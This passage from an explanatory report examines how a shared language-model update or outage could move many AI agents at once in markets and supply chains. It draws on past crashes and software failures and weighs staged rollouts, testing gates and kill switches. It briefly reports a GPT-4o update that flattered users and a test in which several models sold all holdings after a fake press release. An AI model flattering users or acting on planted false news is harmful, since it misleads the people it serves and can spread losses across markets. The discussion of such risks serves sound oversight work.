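| Addresses releasing any lasting contract, day of disruption | 0.94 | 0.84–1.05 |
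| Arbitrage trades during outage hours | 0.99 | 0.96–1.02 |

Outages at Anthropic or OpenAI seem to delay new trading software, while bots already in use keep trading. The delays suggest that the bots' operators use AI, but only to write and test code. Continued trading alone would have suggested that they don't use it at all. Wu attributes the second dip to development time, since an interruption early in the work delays a release planned for two days later.

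The figures for an eight-hour disruption come from a statistical model in which the effect scales with the length of the outage. Most outages are shorter, and by the same formula a four-hour one would reduce releases that day to about 82% of normal. The results are less consistent on Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. The number of operators releasing trading contracts there fell to 88% of normal two days after an eight-hour disruption, but the hourly rate of new trading contracts didn't fall during outages. Existing bots on Base traded at their normal rate, as on Ethereum.

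One kind of automated trade, the liquidation, did become less common during outages. In a liquidation, a bot repays part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and takes some of the collateral at a discount. The number of liquidations dropped to between a quarter and a half of normal, depending on the sample. Wu does not explain the drop. Liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, so the outages may have happened between bursts. A calming effect like the one He reports for stocks would also reduce liquidations, but testing that would require data on the price movements that trigger them.

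Cryptocurrency markets never close, so outages at other times of day can also reveal effects there. Wu cites two other 2026 working papers that use outages this way, one by Cao, Wang and Yang on liquidity and one by Wang, Zhang and Menon on price impact.

### Acting through a model or using it to write software

Wu's results distinguish two kinds of dependence. An agent with *run-time dependence* calls the model while it works, so it needs the model for its next decision. Software has only *build-time dependence* if a developer used the model to write it but it runs without the model. People who ask a chatbot for advice are a third case, because they can still act without it.

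| Use of the model | When the model goes down | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent calls it for each decision | The agent stops or uses a substitute | The next decision may differ |
| A person asks it for advice | The person waits, looks elsewhere or decides alone | The advice may differ, and the person decides whether to follow it |
| A developer uses it to write software | Existing software keeps running, but new releases may wait | Existing software stays the same |

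Only agents in the first row can change their behavior as soon as a provider updates the model, so a count of trading programs written with AI would greatly overstate how many an update could alter at once. The bots on Ethereum are very unlikely to belong in that row. New blocks of transactions arrive every 12 seconds, but the winning bots decide within milliseconds, and a call to a language model takes several seconds. This limit may not apply in slower markets. A buying agent in the packaging trade, for example, has plenty of time to call the model before it answers each offer.

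Build-time dependence can also spread a bad update, but more slowly. If a faulty model writes a flawed risk check for several firms in the same week, each firm's software starts to misbehave when the firm releases it, perhaps days or weeks apart. Restoring the old model wouldn't fix the code already in use. The bug that sometimes made Claude put errors into code in August and September 2025 could have left flawed code of this kind. An agent that calls the model at run time would usually recover as soon as the provider restored the old version, unless its memory or its partners had changed.

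### The difference between losing a model and getting a new one

An outage removes a model's influence on investors, while an update changes it. Suppose 100 investors follow a model's advice, and on a normal day 50 buy and 50 sell. If the model goes down and they all wait, trading volume falls but buyers and sellers stay balanced. If an update makes the model's advice slightly more pessimistic, so that 40 buy and 60 sell, volume stays the same but sellers outnumber buyers by 20. The outage studies are good at detecting changes in volume, but an update could do more harm by shifting the balance between buyers and sellers. A large effect during outages therefore shows that many traders depend on a model, but not how far or in which direction a new version would move them.

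Users can tell when a service is down and look for an alternative, but they have no reason to look after a silent update because the model still answers as usual. The outages in He's study also typically lasted less than two hours, compared with four or five days for the GPT-4o update, so other traders had little time to adapt.

Outages can help identify the stocks most exposed to a model update, which are probably those that trade much less when ChatGPT is down. To measure a change in the model's advice directly, a researcher would need records of its answers. A study by Ecker and colleagues used such records from a large AI provider and found that the overall tone of the answers about a stock correlated with the stock's abnormal return that day. Similar records from before and after an update could show whether the advice had changed and whether trading followed.

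Most users in the stock market studies were people taking advice, so the results are a poor guide to how fast agents would react. The half-hour delay that Cheng and colleagues found probably reflects the time people take to read, think and finish what they had already planned. An agent that calls the model before every trade doesn't have this delay, and it may act without anyone checking its decisions first.

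## Earlier episodes of synchronized algorithms and faulty updates

The ChatGPT outages lasted only an hour or two and removed a model rather than changing it. Older episodes show the harm automated rules can do when they keep running. In the market crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010, many traders followed similar rules that had not recently changed. The failures at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 began with a software change.

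### Selling by formula in October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Over four trading days it lost 31%, and American shares as a whole lost about $1 trillion. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, attributed much of the selling to a strategy called *portfolio insurance*.

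Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to share in a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A vendor's computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares, and that amount shrank as the market fell. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

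One fund can safely follow a rule to sell shares as prices fall if other investors are willing to buy. In October 1987, portfolio insurance, which used such a rule, covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The decline began on Wednesday, October 14, when the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected and members of Congress proposed removing tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close, the market had fallen about 10%. Under the portfolio insurers' models, that drop required at least $12 billion of sales, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one insurer told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

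This backlog made matters worse because other traders could anticipate the sales. Some hedge funds, pension funds and investment banks sold ahead of the portfolio insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell to repay customers who were withdrawing money. On Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers (traders who continually buy and sell). Three portfolio insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly.

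The task force's figures imply that American shares were worth about $3.75 trillion before the crash, so portfolio insurance covered roughly 2% of them. Yet portfolio insurers accounted for about 15% of that Monday's combined trading in shares and futures. A model's share of investment accounts could similarly understate its influence in a crash if its agents trade far more than other investors when prices fall.

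On Tuesday, the market came close to breaking down. Before the opening, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and the Dow rose nearly 200 points in the first hour. Insurers then resumed selling, and the futures price fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago exchange suspended trading. With most insurers shut out, the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 points after futures trading resumed, then recovered again as large companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

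Prices rose when most of the formula selling stopped and fell when it restarted, which is unusually direct evidence that this selling affected prices. But the suspension also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares, and the alarming futures price that had made investors expect further falls.

*Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. London's market was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, so American trading formulas can't explain the whole decline, though they better explain its speed.

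### Funds with similar holdings in August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds use computer models to choose shares. Many buy shares that the models rate as cheap and bet a similar amount against those rated as expensive, so a rise or fall in the whole market hardly affects the funds. In the week of August 6, 2007, a number of these funds suffered unprecedented losses.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that the losses began when someone rapidly closed one or more large portfolios. The seller was probably a fund or a bank's trading desk that needed to raise cash or reduce risk. Selling the shares it had bought pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed their prices up. Any fund with similar holdings lost money on both. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same directions.

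This happened even though the funds had built their models separately and kept them secret. They ended up with similar holdings, presumably because they used much the same company data and published research. Similar holdings can leave a market fragile for months before anything goes wrong, and one forced seller may be enough to reveal it.

Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to identify two likely waves of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and from the opening until 1:00 p.m. on August 6. From August 8, traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers withdrew much of their money. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy of this kind, which lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after.

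In Khandani and Lo's earlier paper, a simple simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and regained about 6% on the fourth, Friday, August 10. That rebound suggests that forced selling, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved prices. The wider unwinding lasted from July until the end of the year. Khandani and Lo inferred this from fund returns, price records and simulations, without seeing the funds' holdings, so it remains uncertain who sold first and how many funds held similar positions.

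The damage was to the prices of individual shares, as with the crowding in Kohli's simulation, so a whole-market index would have been a poor way to detect it.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Investors were already nervous on May 6, 2010, because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their report at length.

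That rule creates feedback through volume. If nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though no new buyers have arrived. The regulators found this kind of trading. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

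By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Many individual shares and funds kept falling for several more minutes because other automated traders had withdrawn. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. By 3:08 p.m., most prices had recovered. The crash had briefly erased nearly $1 trillion, according to Wang and Saxena.

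### The dispute over the large seller

The mutual fund company was Waddell & Reed. In a statement reproduced in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall and argued that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, also defended the company. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, it made less than 5% of all sales.

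These figures are compatible with the regulators' account, in which Waddell & Reed sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the rest afterwards. But a share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when the same contracts change hands many times. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade to separate traders who built up large positions over the day from those who passed contracts on. During the fall, the large sellers' net sales exceeded the large buyers' net purchases by about 34,000 contracts, which is close to the number Waddell & Reed sold in that period.

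The traders who normally fill such gaps had far too little capacity. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to hedge, which would have spread the fall to the stock market. The evidence therefore favors the regulators' view that the sale was unusually disruptive, although nobody can know what other sellers would have done without it. CME Group also had a commercial interest in defending its market.

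Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit" for the crash. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence that trading between the futures and stock markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. In 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who the CFTC said had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he intended to cancel.

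### Fast traders that did nothing new

Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders made about 34% of trades by volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. They bought as prices began to fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices kept falling. The relationship between price changes and their holdings did not change significantly during the fall, but the test covered less than 14 minutes of falling prices, so it could have missed a moderate change.

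These traders could still do harm while acting as usual. On a normal day, they made 55% of the sales in which the seller immediately accepts a buyer's offer just before a price drop, compared with 34% overall. They followed much the same pattern on May 6. Such sales do little damage when thousands of offers to buy are waiting, but each one can move the price much further when few offers remain.

A provider that tests a new model only in calm conditions could miss the same danger, even if the tests measure the agents' behavior correctly.

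### Knight Capital's faulty installation

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software before the market opened on August 1, 2012. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, still activated an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. This function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through.

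According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an automated system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function there too.

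Knight lost more than $460 million, and its trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks. Although Knight was a very large participant, the wider market carried on because other firms did not have the fault and could profit by taking the other side of its trades. A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

### CrowdStrike's update

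CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules. One rule needed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing one, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was disproportionately large because airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations used Falcon on essential machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

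Customers could protect themselves from faulty new versions of Falcon by staying one or two versions behind. That didn't help here, because CrowdStrike sent its detection files to all customers regardless of version. Deployers who run their AI agents on a fixed model snapshot get similarly partial protection, because the snapshot fixes only the model's weights.

The failure's effects spread beyond the affected computers. Delta Air Lines, for instance, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days as it struggled to match crews with planes. But there was little of the feedback seen in the market crashes, because a crashed computer at one company did not cause computers at other companies to crash.

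### Whether any case combines a shared change with feedback

| Episode | Common cause | Share affected | Feedback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Similar selling formulas | About 2% of shares by value, but 15% of trading on October 19 | Falling prices led to more selling | Partial rebound the next day |
| August 2007 | Similar holdings | Unknown number of funds | Losses forced further sales | Sharp rebound on August 10, but unwinding until year's end |
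| May 2010 | Fast traders with similar limits on their holdings, facing one large seller | 16 fast accounts with 29% of E-mini volume | Rising volume sped up the sale, and buyers withdrew | About 36 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Faulty installation | One firm | Weak, since other firms traded normally | 45 minutes to stop, but the firm needed a rescue |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One vendor's update | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those on Windows | Very little between computers | 78 minutes to withdraw, about ten days to repair nearly all |

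None of these five cases involved both a supplier's change that reached many participants at once and participants who then reacted to one another. The 1987 crash came closest in structure because a few vendors ran formulas for many clients, so a vendor that made its formula more sensitive could have increased selling by all its clients. But no such change set off the crash, and the formulas responded to a falling market as their designers intended.

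Bitcoin is a partial example of the combination. Computers called miners, rather than a central record-keeper, add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger, which works only if they agree on which blocks are valid. In February 2013, developers released version 0.8 of the main Bitcoin software, which used a different database. On March 11, a miner produced a block with an unusually large number of transaction inputs, which the new version accepted and many older copies rejected. The ledger split in two, with about 60% of the network's computing power on the new version's side, according to Gavin Andresen's *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*.

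Miners now had to guess which ledger others would keep, since work on the abandoned one would be wasted. The old version couldn't accept the big block, but the new version could accept either ledger and would follow whichever had more computing power behind it. Two large groups of miners therefore left the larger side and went back to the old version, and the rest of the network rejoined them within hours.

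This update ran for weeks without such trouble before one unusual block caused interacting programs to stop following the same convention. But miners had installed the update themselves, on different days. No well-documented case seems to exist in which a supplier changed many interacting participants at the same moment and their reactions then worsened the damage.

### How well the comparison fits language-model agents

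Kohli argues that AI agents managing people's savings combine the common formula, overlapping holdings and automatic selling that contributed to the earlier crashes. The main difference is that a few institutions chose the old strategies, whereas millions of clients may choose the same model. Kohli's replays of past crashes illustrate this argument but can't confirm it, because the simulated agents follow rules that Kohli wrote.

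Language models decide more slowly than older trading programs, so they are less likely to start another crash like that of 2010. A model that takes several seconds to answer can't trade thousands of contracts back and forth in 14 seconds. But slowness is only a partial defence, because the 1987 crash took four trading days to develop, and the portfolio insurers' delay did harm by letting other traders sell ahead of them. Slow agents would be safest where people have time to bring in new buyers, as companies did by buying back their own shares on the Tuesday after the 1987 crash.

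Varied instructions are better protection. Portfolio insurers all sold when the market fell, whereas agents on one language model may write code, answer customers or buy packaging, and even two trading agents may have opposite goals. Variety helps less if deployers copy from each other. Wang and Saxena note that developers reuse a few published designs for trading agents, the most popular of which has over 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub. When they gave models from three companies the fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000, all three models sold their entire holding.

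Human review currently limits the danger more than anything else, since few financial firms give their agents much autonomy. It works best when a mistake is visible in a single decision. In 1987, a reviewer at one pension fund would have had little reason to stop a sale, because each sale made sense for the fund that made it. Review can also fail when the signs are clear, as it did with Knight's 97 emails. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

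Other differences make agents more worrying than the older programs. The programs of 1987 traded shares and futures, whereas companies in many industries use the same few language models. An update could therefore disrupt a manufacturer, its suppliers and its bank in the same week, much as CrowdStrike's did. Most of those businesses have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading. But a failure across many industries would not necessarily create feedback, because an agent that writes software and one that books freight don't push the same price up or down. It could still consist of many small, separate problems.

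Unannounced changes also make a shift harder to recognise. Traders in 1987 knew about portfolio insurance and could estimate how much selling was still to come. This encouraged some to sell early, so secrecy might sometimes slow a crash, but it would also leave people unsure whether their own agent, the market or the model had changed. CrowdStrike's customers knew something was wrong as soon as their screens turned blue. But OpenAI took two days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, and Anthropic took weeks to trace some of its faults, because the models kept giving plausible answers.

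Agents would be easier to repair than the computers that CrowdStrike disabled. They call a model on the provider's servers, so the provider can restore the old version without sending technicians to each customer. But the provider can't undo what the agents did in the meantime. When Knight stopped its faulty program, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Similarly, if purchasing agents had accepted high prices in year-long packaging contracts, their companies would still have those contracts even if the provider corrected the model the next day.

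## Ways to spread out or contain a shared change

Restoring an old model can't cancel contracts that agents have already signed, so it helps to limit a bad update before it reaches every agent. Deployers, providers and regulators can reduce the share of agents that change, slow the change or restrict what changed agents can do. Researchers have tested few of these measures against a real model update, so the evidence for them comes mostly from arithmetic, simulations and experience with other software.

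### Fixing a version

A deployer whose agent runs on a snapshot chooses when to move to a new version. If the 300 packaging buyers each pick their own date over six months, fewer than two move on an average day. A company whose agent starts to overpay can then see that its competitors are paying less. Companies that wait go without the new version's improvements until they move. The protection is also incomplete, because providers can still change the prompts and classifiers around a snapshot, and some providers don't document a dependable snapshot.

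If the provider retires the old version on a single date, using fixed versions only postpones the shared change. Suppose 200 of the 300 companies wait until the old version shuts down to switch. Those 200 agents then change together, and the average acceptance rate rises by 20 percentage points in a day, compared with 30 if every agent had used an alias. Waiting can also make the change larger. Providers upgrade their models so often that a company that keeps one version for most of a year may skip several others. The effects of the skipped versions could add up, though they might partly cancel.

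A provider could avoid the rush by giving customers different retirement dates for the old version, for example moving 30 companies a week for ten weeks. The provider would have to keep the old version running longer, which costs money and ties up computers that could run the new one.

### Testing an update before adopting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers treat a model update like a new part from a supplier. The deployer writes a "production contract" that states what the model must do, then groups tests by the harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured reply correctly and produce no security violations. If the update fails, the deployer changes the prompt or workflow, or uses a fallback, and tests again.

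Separate groups are useful because a good average can hide a serious fault. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues, database and login functions stayed fairly stable across Claude models, while tasks that required structured data changed more. But the trial ran each prompt only a few times and could easily have missed a rare fault. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would pass five runs in a row 77% of the time. The researchers leave open how many runs are enough and how strict the thresholds should be, and they note that continual testing is expensive.

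In the packaging trade, a company could easily find a large fault. It would need about 36 trial negotiations with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 20% to 50%. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100. A small company might reasonably skip the larger test, although a five-point shift across all 300 buyers could still raise prices.

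A gate also needs a way to keep the update out. If the agent uses an alias, the new version is already making decisions when the test begins. For banks, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose software that regularly checks with the provider which version is running. A version change can alter an agent's status in the bank's register, and an agent without valid status can't run. This would miss changes that leave the version name the same. It could also stop many banks' agents on the same day, until staff had retested them.

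Even a perfect test of one agent can miss a problem that appears only when many agents change. Suppose 100 companies each use an agent to route one delivery van. The vans split evenly between two roads, and every trip takes 45 minutes. One company tests an update that makes its agent always pick the first road. With one extra van on that road, the trip takes only 45.5 minutes, so the update passes. If all 100 companies run the same test and adopt the update, every van takes the first road and every trip takes 70 minutes.

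### Releasing an update in stages

A provider can update its customers' agents a few at a time. If its model serves 40% of the packaging buyers and it updates a tenth of them each day for ten days, each step shifts 4% of the market's agents. The table shows how the average acceptance rate changes if the update adds 30 points to each updated agent's rate. The last column shows a different case, in which one model serves every agent and the update changes the format of the messages they send each other.

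| Day | Share of market updated (40% model) | Rise in average acceptance rate | Mismatched meetings (one model serves everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.2 points | 18% |
| 3 | 12% | 3.6 points | 42% |
| 5 | 20% | 6 points | 50% |
| 7 | 28% | 8.4 points | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 12 points | 0% |

Staging helps with the acceptance rate. The total shift is still 12 points, but it arrives at 1.2 points a day, which gives sellers and other buyers time to respond and the provider time to stop the release. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, and by then a ten-day release would have reached only 8% of this market. Staging also means that updated and unchanged agents work on the same days, which makes it easier to tell a fault in the update from a change in the market.

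The same schedule would protect the stag hunt for a while. If an update makes 40 of the 100 agents hunt hare, releasing it to all of them at once leaves only 60% hunting stag, which is below the 75% tipping point, and stag hunting ends immediately. If four agents switch each day, 76% still hunt stag after six days. The share falls to 72% on the seventh day, so the provider has six days to notice the change and stop the rollout.

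The first stage of a rollout may not last long enough to reveal a subtle fault. Anthropic took weeks to trace its routing bug, which at first affected very few requests. A small first stage limits the damage but also makes it harder to detect. Customers in that stage bear the risk of new faults on everyone else's behalf, while those updated last wait longer for repairs and improvements.

Staging a change to the message format does harm because mismatches peak when half the agents have switched. Over the ten days, the failures add up to 3.3 days' worth of meetings. An instant switch causes no failures, provided that every agent changes at once and no stored instruction or memory keeps any of them on the old format. If the model serves only 40% of the agents, mismatches reach 48% under either schedule, and staging only delays them.

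Two kinds of staging could avoid the half-and-half problem. The provider could first teach every agent to read both formats, which can safely happen in stages, and then tell them to send the new one. Bitcoin's version 0.8 partly had this property because it could accept either ledger, which made the repair much easier. Or the provider could update one group at a time, choosing groups whose members deal mostly with each other. If the market has ten equal regions and only a tenth of meetings are between regions, switching one region at a time keeps mismatches below 6%.

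No published study seems to test staged model releases among interacting agents. The closest evidence is Kohli's finding that spreading agents' trades over five days reduced the worst market falls, but this intervention slowed trading rather than the introduction of a new model.

### Using several providers and varied rules

Dividing agents among providers reduces the share of agents that any one update can reach. In Kohli's simulation, this worked well against a fault at one provider but did nothing against selling caused by similar risk rules. A deployer that uses two providers has to write and test its instructions twice, and may have to give some of the work to the weaker model.

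Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue on theoretical grounds that regulators should limit reliance on any single base model before something goes wrong. They treat a bad update as a shock to all the agents on one model, and prove that its contribution to extreme losses has a minimum that adding more agents doesn't lower. Separating agents, or making them differ enough that a fault in one doesn't carry over to another, can keep harm from spreading, but in their analysis it doesn't lower that minimum.

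Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim, that detection and reversal can't substitute for prevention, applies to irreversible harm and assumes that reviewers can't intercept the action that causes it. That assumption fits an agent that signs a year-long contract on its own, but fits less well if a person must approve the contract the next morning, because a provider or deployer could find the fault overnight. They call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative, so a regulator can't use it to decide how much concentration is too much.

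Varying instructions and thresholds keeps agents from all reacting at the same point, even though the update still reaches them. For example, 100 trading agents with orders to sell after a 10% fall will all sell together. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 5% and 15%, about ten sell for each further percentage point the price falls, which gives buyers more time to appear. In Kohli's simulation, varying the risk rules was among the most effective single remedies.

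This protection is most dependable when the limits are enforced outside the model. Purchasing software that rejects any price more than 5% above last quarter's will do so whichever version of the model is negotiating. But a limit written in the prompt depends on how the model reads it, and an update can change that. Varied limits also have a drawback, because if one limit is best, most deployers will be using a slightly worse one. But a regulator that told every firm to adopt the same "safe" limit would bring back the synchronized reaction.

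### Halting agents and keeping a human fallback

Officials have shown the most public interest in emergency stops. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked for a "kill switch" in a speech in May 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Popowicz (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raises the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presents this as something to explore in simulations, not as settled policy.

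A halt gives people time to respond, and the five-second pause in May 2010 suggests that even a very short one can steady prices. But a halt needs a visible trigger, such as a sudden price fall, so buying agents that gradually accepted higher prices wouldn't set one off. A bad model update may also take days to diagnose, and a market can't easily stay shut for that long. If trading restarts while the agents still run on the faulty version, they may do the same thing again.

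The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that switching off one model is practical, but most of the affected developers' recorded work then moved to one substitute. A kill switch can therefore cause a shared change of its own, and its effect depends greatly on what the agents do when it operates. Canceling open orders and waiting for a person is fairly harmless, but if thousands of agents sell everything before they stop, they could start the kind of crash the switch is meant to prevent.

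The economist Markus Brunnermeier is more sceptical of emergency stops. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he writes that circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion" in a future where AI agents understand how people respond but people can't reliably anticipate the agents. He recommends segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, and simpler, more robust rules for central banks.

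Segmentation would keep an update from directly reaching part of the market. People would also keep trading there, so they would still know how if the agents had to stop. The update's effects could still spread there, however, if any traders could buy in one segment and sell in the other. In 1987, such traders spread the fall from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market. Stronger barriers would prevent this but leave fewer buyers and sellers in each segment, so an ordinary trade would move prices more. Brunnermeier calls his policy sketch speculative, confines it to extreme scenarios and thinks AI's benefits in finance probably outweigh its risks.

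### Auditing a whole population

The van example shows why someone has to test many agents together. A useful audit would run a sample of deployed agents, with their real instructions, on the old and new versions of the model and measure how far their average behavior moves. It should then let the agents interact, since a change that looks harmless in each agent may still crowd a road or break a convention.

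Central banks have begun to build simulated markets for testing AI agents. Hall argued in 2024 that firms should test trading AI in "multi-agent sandbox environments", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. Breeden describes experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, to find which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The project, Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These simulations could test an update quite easily by changing the model halfway through a run.

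An audit of real agents is harder, because deployers treat their instructions as trade secrets and don't know which models their rivals use. Regulators will soon know more about which suppliers firms share. From March 18, 2027, British financial firms will have to report their important outside suppliers under new common rules, which should help identify concentrations, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). A list of suppliers gives a rough idea of how many firms an update could reach, but not of how much it would change their agents' behavior.

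### What the authorities have concluded

Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026, the Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but it expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly. The Treasury Committee thought the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

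On November 19, 2026, the Financial Policy Committee made a narrower judgement, that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions "continued to appear limited". According to Business Quarter, the October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, though very few had given agents more autonomy than that. Firms are therefore handing over authority quickly enough that the March judgement is already a little dated.

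The committee also said that even if every agent acts as intended, common responses to information or incentives could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to react. It wants firms to test and monitor agents rather than assume that they will behave as intended. It says system-level safeguards will need to be assessed for adequacy as agents gain autonomy, but it did not choose any such safeguard. Britain already has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to finance, and the Treasury added five companies to it on November 17. The committee expects this regime to address some of the risks from frontier AI only partially.

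Hall warned more sharply that month that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. According to Business Quarter, the 12 practices cover subjects including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Firms can mostly apply these practices on their own, and doing so should catch many faulty updates, but many well-run firms could still adopt the same faulty update.

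### Who bears the cost

Most of these measures cost the company that adopts them more than it gains from them. Suppose 100 firms can each gain $10,000 a year by using the best model, but each firm that uses it adds $20,000 to the expected cost of a common failure, shared equally by all 100. A firm that uses the model gains $10,000 and bears only $200 of the cost it adds, so it is better off using it whatever the others do. If all 100 use it, each expects to lose $20,000 from common failures and ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had used it.

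The numbers are invented, but Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about cyberattacks. In their model, firms whose agents can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm each firm's failure does to the others. They use this result to argue for regulation. The same reasoning applies to a faulty update if it harms anyone besides the firms that adopt it.

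Testing has a milder version of the problem. A company that spends a week finding a fault helps every other customer if it publishes the result, but it alone pays for the week, so it may prefer to wait and let others go first. Waiting spreads out the adoption dates, unless the provider's retirement deadline makes customers switch at the same time. The provider is better placed to pay for testing, because it can run 1,100 trial negotiations once for all 300 buyers. It also decides how to stage a release. But it doesn't bear most of the losses from a disrupted market, and a rival that releases faster may take its customers.

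Making someone liable for losses would give them more reason to prevent those losses. The Financial Policy Committee wants rapid answers on accountability, liability and redress for agents that act for consumers, and asks for records that identify which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. These records would be more useful to a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing than to a company that lost money because thousands of other people's agents changed at once, each within its permissions. To trace that company's loss to an update, the records would also have to include the model version behind each action, which deployers can log only if the provider discloses it.
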